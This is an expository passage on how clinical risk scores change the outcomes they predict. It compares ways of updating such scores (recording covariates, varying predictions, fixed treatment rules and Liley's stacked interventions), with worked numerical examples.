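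Boeken and colleagues prove that the method requires Z to account for the score's entire influence on the outcome. If a high score also led a nurse to call the patient, for example, Z would have to include the call. Before the score is in use, no data can show whether anything is missing from Z. Doctors' stated intentions may also be unreliable, because doctors may think less carefully when they know a score is about to appear, or may have learned from earlier scores.

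The method also needs overlap, which is missing from Boeken and colleagues' demonstration of how to correct a refitted score. In their simulation, doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 50% and no one else, so there are no outcomes for untreated people above that threshold. The method still recovers those people's native risk because the simulated risk follows a logistic curve and the analysts fit a logistic model, which can extrapolate from people at lower risk. Real risks may not follow a logistic curve.

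Native risk is a good target if doctors use the score as an alarm. Suppose a treatment brings each patient's risk to a known level, and doctors treat anyone whose score is above that level. Boeken and colleagues prove that a native-risk score then leads to the fewest events and, among all scores that do so, to the fewest treatments. This result assumes the hospital can treat everyone who would benefit.

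### Learning the effect of the prediction itself

Analysts who don't know what doctors did can instead study how outcomes depend on the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this requires a record of every prediction, and either random variation in the predictions or one of the special conditions described earlier.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy a forecast loses by ignoring the effect of predictions. Suppose the outcome includes a term equal to α times the prediction. When a hospital replaces one model with another, the mean squared error of a forecast fitted under the old model rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. In the linear example with b = 0.5, α is −0.5, so replacing a score of 60% with the refitted score of 30% adds 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225 to the squared error. This is the square of a 15-percentage-point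 error, because the new score is 30% but 45% of patients have the event.

Analysts can estimate α by adding random noise to the scores. Suppose the hospital randomly raises or lowers a score of 60% by five points. The event rate is 27.5% among patients with a score of 65% and 32.5% among those with a score of 55%, which gives a slope of −0.5. With 4,200 patients in each group, the slope has a standard error of about 0.1. The analysts can then predict the event rate under a score of 50% with a standard error of about one percentage point. To estimate native risk, however, they have to extend the line down to a score of zero, where the standard error is about six points even if the response is linear.

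Small amounts of noise therefore help more with planning small updates than with recovering native risk. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues likewise advise changing a model gradually and keeping it close to the one that produced the data.

Some systems already contain suitable noise, for example because their designers add it to protect privacy. Random variation in treatment decisions can serve the same purpose if analysts record those decisions. But regulations prevent a lender from simply assigning interest rates at random to see who repays.

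When patients compete for a fixed number of appointments, an effect estimated from random changes to individual scores overstates what a new model could achieve, because raising everyone's score does not create more appointments.

### Fixing the response

Liley and colleagues also suggest telling doctors exactly what to do at each score, for example to stop a certain drug whenever the score is above 50%. The score stays the same from year to year, and the hospital updates the rule:

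1. Using data from a year without a score, analysts estimate f and choose the rule that prevents the most events within the budget.
2. Doctors follow the rule for a year. Because the analysts know the rule, they can calculate each patient's covariates after the intervention without measuring them again.
3. The analysts estimate f again from the calculated covariates and the year's outcomes, choose a new rule, and repeat the process.

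In the drug example, the rule stops the drug for every patient who scores 30%. The analysts correctly record these patients as off the drug and find an admission rate of 20%. If drift raises this rate to 23% the following year, they will see the change.

But they will not see any change in the risk of patients on the drug, because nobody in this group takes it any more. Liley and colleagues assume that f changes little from one year to the next, so the old estimate may be good enough for a while. But if a safer version of the drug came onto the market, the hospital would still take patients off it. The hospital could avoid this by exempting a few randomly chosen patients from the rule, but those patients would be at much the same disadvantage as patients in a holdout set.

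The calculation also depends on doctors following the rule. If they leave a fifth of these patients on the drug, the group's admission rate is 22%. Analysts who assume full compliance will mistake 22% for the risk of patients off the drug and underestimate how much stopping it helps.

Unrecorded covariates cause a more serious problem. Suppose the rule also tells doctors to treat any high blood pressure they find. The analysts have no blood pressure readings, so they can't tell whose blood pressure changed. The group's admission rate falls from 30% to 10%, and the analysts attribute the whole fall to stopping the drug. When they next allocate appointments, they may tell doctors to stop the drug but not to treat blood pressure. They would expect a rate of 10% and get 20%. Liley and colleagues list how to handle unrecorded covariates as an open problem.

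Liley doubts that hospitals can usually specify such rules. A doctor who learns that a patient's heart attack risk has risen may schedule more frequent appointments and recommend lifestyle changes. These measures affect many risk factors at once, and their effects are hard to measure, let alone calculate in advance.

A fixed rule may also count as a medical device, because it specifies the treatment for a given risk score instead of leaving the choice to the doctor. In 2021, Liley and colleagues cited guidance from the UK's medicines regulator and warned that specifying the intervention could bring the whole procedure under device regulation. They added that the EU treated each updated score as a new tool. If regulators treated updated rules in the same way, a hospital would need a new evaluation each time it revised its rule. The US FDA now accepts change control plans, which might cover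 such revisions.

### Acting on every score in turn

Liley's own proposal, stacked interventions, lets doctors decide how to respond. The hospital keeps all its old scores, and doctors act on each in turn as though it were the patient's current risk. Liley and colleagues had earlier called this "successive adjuvancy", because each new score is used alongside the previous ones instead of replacing them.

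In year 0 no score is in use, and the analysts fit ρ₀. In year 1 doctors act on ρ₀, and the analysts fit ρ₁ to the January covariates and the outcomes. So far this is the same as naive updating. In year 2, however, doctors act on ρ₀ and then on ρ₁, and the analysts fit ρ₂ to the result. By year e, the covariates x of a new patient go through e responses:

Gₑ(x) = g(ρₑ₋₁(x), … g(ρ₁(x), g(ρ₀(x), x)) …)

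Every score uses the covariates recorded in January. The doctor can act on ρ₀ at the first appointment, ρ₁ at the second, and so on.

Suppose doctors consider a risk of 10% acceptable. Each time they act on a score, they lower the patient's actual risk by half the amount by which the score exceeds 10%. A patient with a native risk of 60% arrives in year 3. At the first appointment, the doctor sees a score of 60% and lowers the risk by 25 points, to 35%. At the second, the doctor sees 35% and lowers the risk to 22.5%, and at the third, the doctor lowers it to 16.25%. This table shows how the scores accumulate for such patients.

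| Year | Scores the doctor acts on | Final risk, which becomes the new score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 2 | 60%, 35% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 60%, 35%, 22.5% | 16.25% |

Under naive updating, a doctor in year 2 would see only the 35% score and lower the patient's risk from 60% to 47.5%. With stacking, the doctor sees that score only after giving the care that brought the risk down to 35%, so the score is correct when the doctor acts on it.

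Analysts need only the January covariates and the outcomes, and don't have to know how doctors respond. Liley suggests using the method for QRISK, a British score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Anyone can use the QRISK calculator, so its developers can't easily withhold scores from a holdout set, but they could publish the old and new calculators together. Each round would be slow because the outcomes can take ten years to observe.

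### When stacked scores settle

Liley's convergence theorem assumes that interventions are "well-intentioned". There must be an acceptable level of risk, ρ_eq, at which doctors change nothing. The response must lower the patient's risk when the score is above ρ_eq and raise it when the score is below. The size of the change, measured on a suitable scale, must be at least γ times the distance between the score and ρ_eq, for some positive γ.

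If the scores are exact and nothing drifts, a patient's risk can then converge only to ρ_eq, because at any other level doctors would still move it towards ρ_eq by some minimum amount each time. If the risk doesn't converge, it must keep crossing ρ_eq. It is furthest from ρ_eq just after a crossing, so its eventual range depends on how far a single response can overshoot.

This range can be very wide. Liley and colleagues found that stacking can even make scores chaotic. This can happen because the function that maps each score to the next can rise in some places and fall in others, unlike the update map in their theorem on naive updating. In their example, native risk is the logistic function of the sum of a fixed and an actionable covariate, and ρ_eq is 50%. The response is strongest when the actionable covariate is large. For an extreme patient, with a fixed covariate of −8 and an actionable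 covariate of 9, the scores would be 73%, 4%, 79%, 2%, 45%, 65%, 12% and 93%. With a different response function, the scores converged for all the patients they plotted.

Stacking tolerates some error in the scores, because each new score reflects the results of all earlier responses, including mistaken ones. If ρ₀ is 50% instead of 60% in the worked example, the patient's risk after the first response is 40% instead of 35%. After the second it is 25% instead of 22.5%, and after the third 17.5% instead of 16.25%, so the effect of the mistake halves with each further response.

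Liley proves a general version of this result. With imperfect scores, a patient's risk no longer converges, but on average it moves towards the interval

ρ_eq ± δ/(γλ)

whenever it is outside it. Here δ limits how much random errors in the scores change the average result of a response. The number λ limits bias: on average, a score must be on the correct side of ρ_eq, and at least λ times as far from it as the true risk is. In a simulation with 100 training records per epoch, δ was about 0.015, γ about 1 and λ was 0.25, so the interval extended six percentage points either side of ρ_eq.

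Drift has a similar effect if it stays within limits. Suppose native risk in the worked example rises from 60% to 70% after year 3. Doctors who act on the three old scores now lower it to 26.25%. The next score is therefore 26.25%, and acting on that as well lowers the risk to about 18%. Liley proves that patients' risks also recover from occasional large shifts if there are enough updates in between. The simulation of this result had about 50 epochs between shifts, or 50 years for a score updated yearly. Liley concedes that the theorem is not reassuring about gradual drift that continues indefinitely.

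### The price of equal risk

Stacking aims to bring everyone to the same acceptable risk, whatever that costs. Liley and colleagues point out that the cost could be arbitrarily large, so stacking does not generally prevent the most events possible within a budget.

The workload also grows with every update. In Liley's simulation of a primary care service, twenty rounds of intervention brought most patients close to the acceptable risk for their age and medical history. With yearly updates, doctors in the twentieth year would have to act on twenty scores for each patient. Liley accepts that the method becomes impractical with too many scores, and suggests restarting from time to time with a new ρ₀, possibly fitted to a holdout set. With a holdout set, the hospital would still occasionally have to withhold scores from some patients.

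Stacking also wastes effort on people whom doctors cannot help. Suppose two patients each have a native risk of 80%. The first responds to treatment like the patient in the worked example, while nothing lowers the second patient's risk. Suppose also that the doctors' effort on a patient in each round is the amount by which the patient's score exceeds 10%. The first patient's scores are 80%, 45% and 27.5%, so three rounds take 1.225 units of effort. The second patient's score stays at 80%, so three rounds take 2.1 units, which is 63% of the doctors' total effort. With further rounds, the total for the first patient would never exceed 1.4 units, while the total for the second would grow by 0.7 units each round.

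The convergence theorem assumes that a response to a high score always lowers the risk, so it doesn't apply to the second patient. Even a treatable patient may run out of options, since a doctor can stop a harmful drug only once.

The theorem's treatment of low-risk patients is also questionable. If the acceptable risk is 10%, the risk of a patient who starts at 2% must rise. Liley justifies this by supposing that doctors redistribute care, which is more plausible for clinic appointments than for a harmful drug. Liley notes that the method can also work with a range of acceptable risks. A range from zero to 10% would seem to remove the need to raise the patient's risk, but the method would then no longer equalise risk.

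### How the methods compare

| Method | What the hospital must record | Main cost | What it estimates or aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording covariates again | Everything doctors may change, before and after they act | A second round of measurements | Risk given a patient's condition after treatment, and how doctors respond |
| Prediction under interventions | Treatments, and everything that influences both treatment and outcome | Detailed records | Risk under a chosen treatment |
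| Recording intended treatment | The same, plus what doctors would do without the score | Doctors' time | Native risk, or the effect of a new score before its release |
| Varying the predictions | Every prediction, with some random variation | Slightly wrong scores for some patients | The effect of small changes to the score |
| Fixing the response | January covariates, outcomes and whether doctors follow the rule | Less freedom for doctors, and possibly device regulation | The fewest events within a budget |
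| Stacking | January covariates and outcomes | Another round of care after each update | The same acceptable risk for everyone |

Liley and colleagues recommend modelling the interventions with more frequent measurements where possible, because this gives a hospital the most flexibility. They suggest fixing the response instead, or as well, where appropriate. They would use a holdout set if a hospital can do neither, and consider stacking suitable only if the scores provably converge and equal risk is the aim.

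More frequent measurements help only if similar patients receive different care. If every doctor follows the same threshold, a hospital that wants to know native risk must either rely on a model to extrapolate or deliberately vary the care some patients receive. It could, for example, withhold those patients' scores, add noise to the scores, or exempt the patients from a treatment rule.
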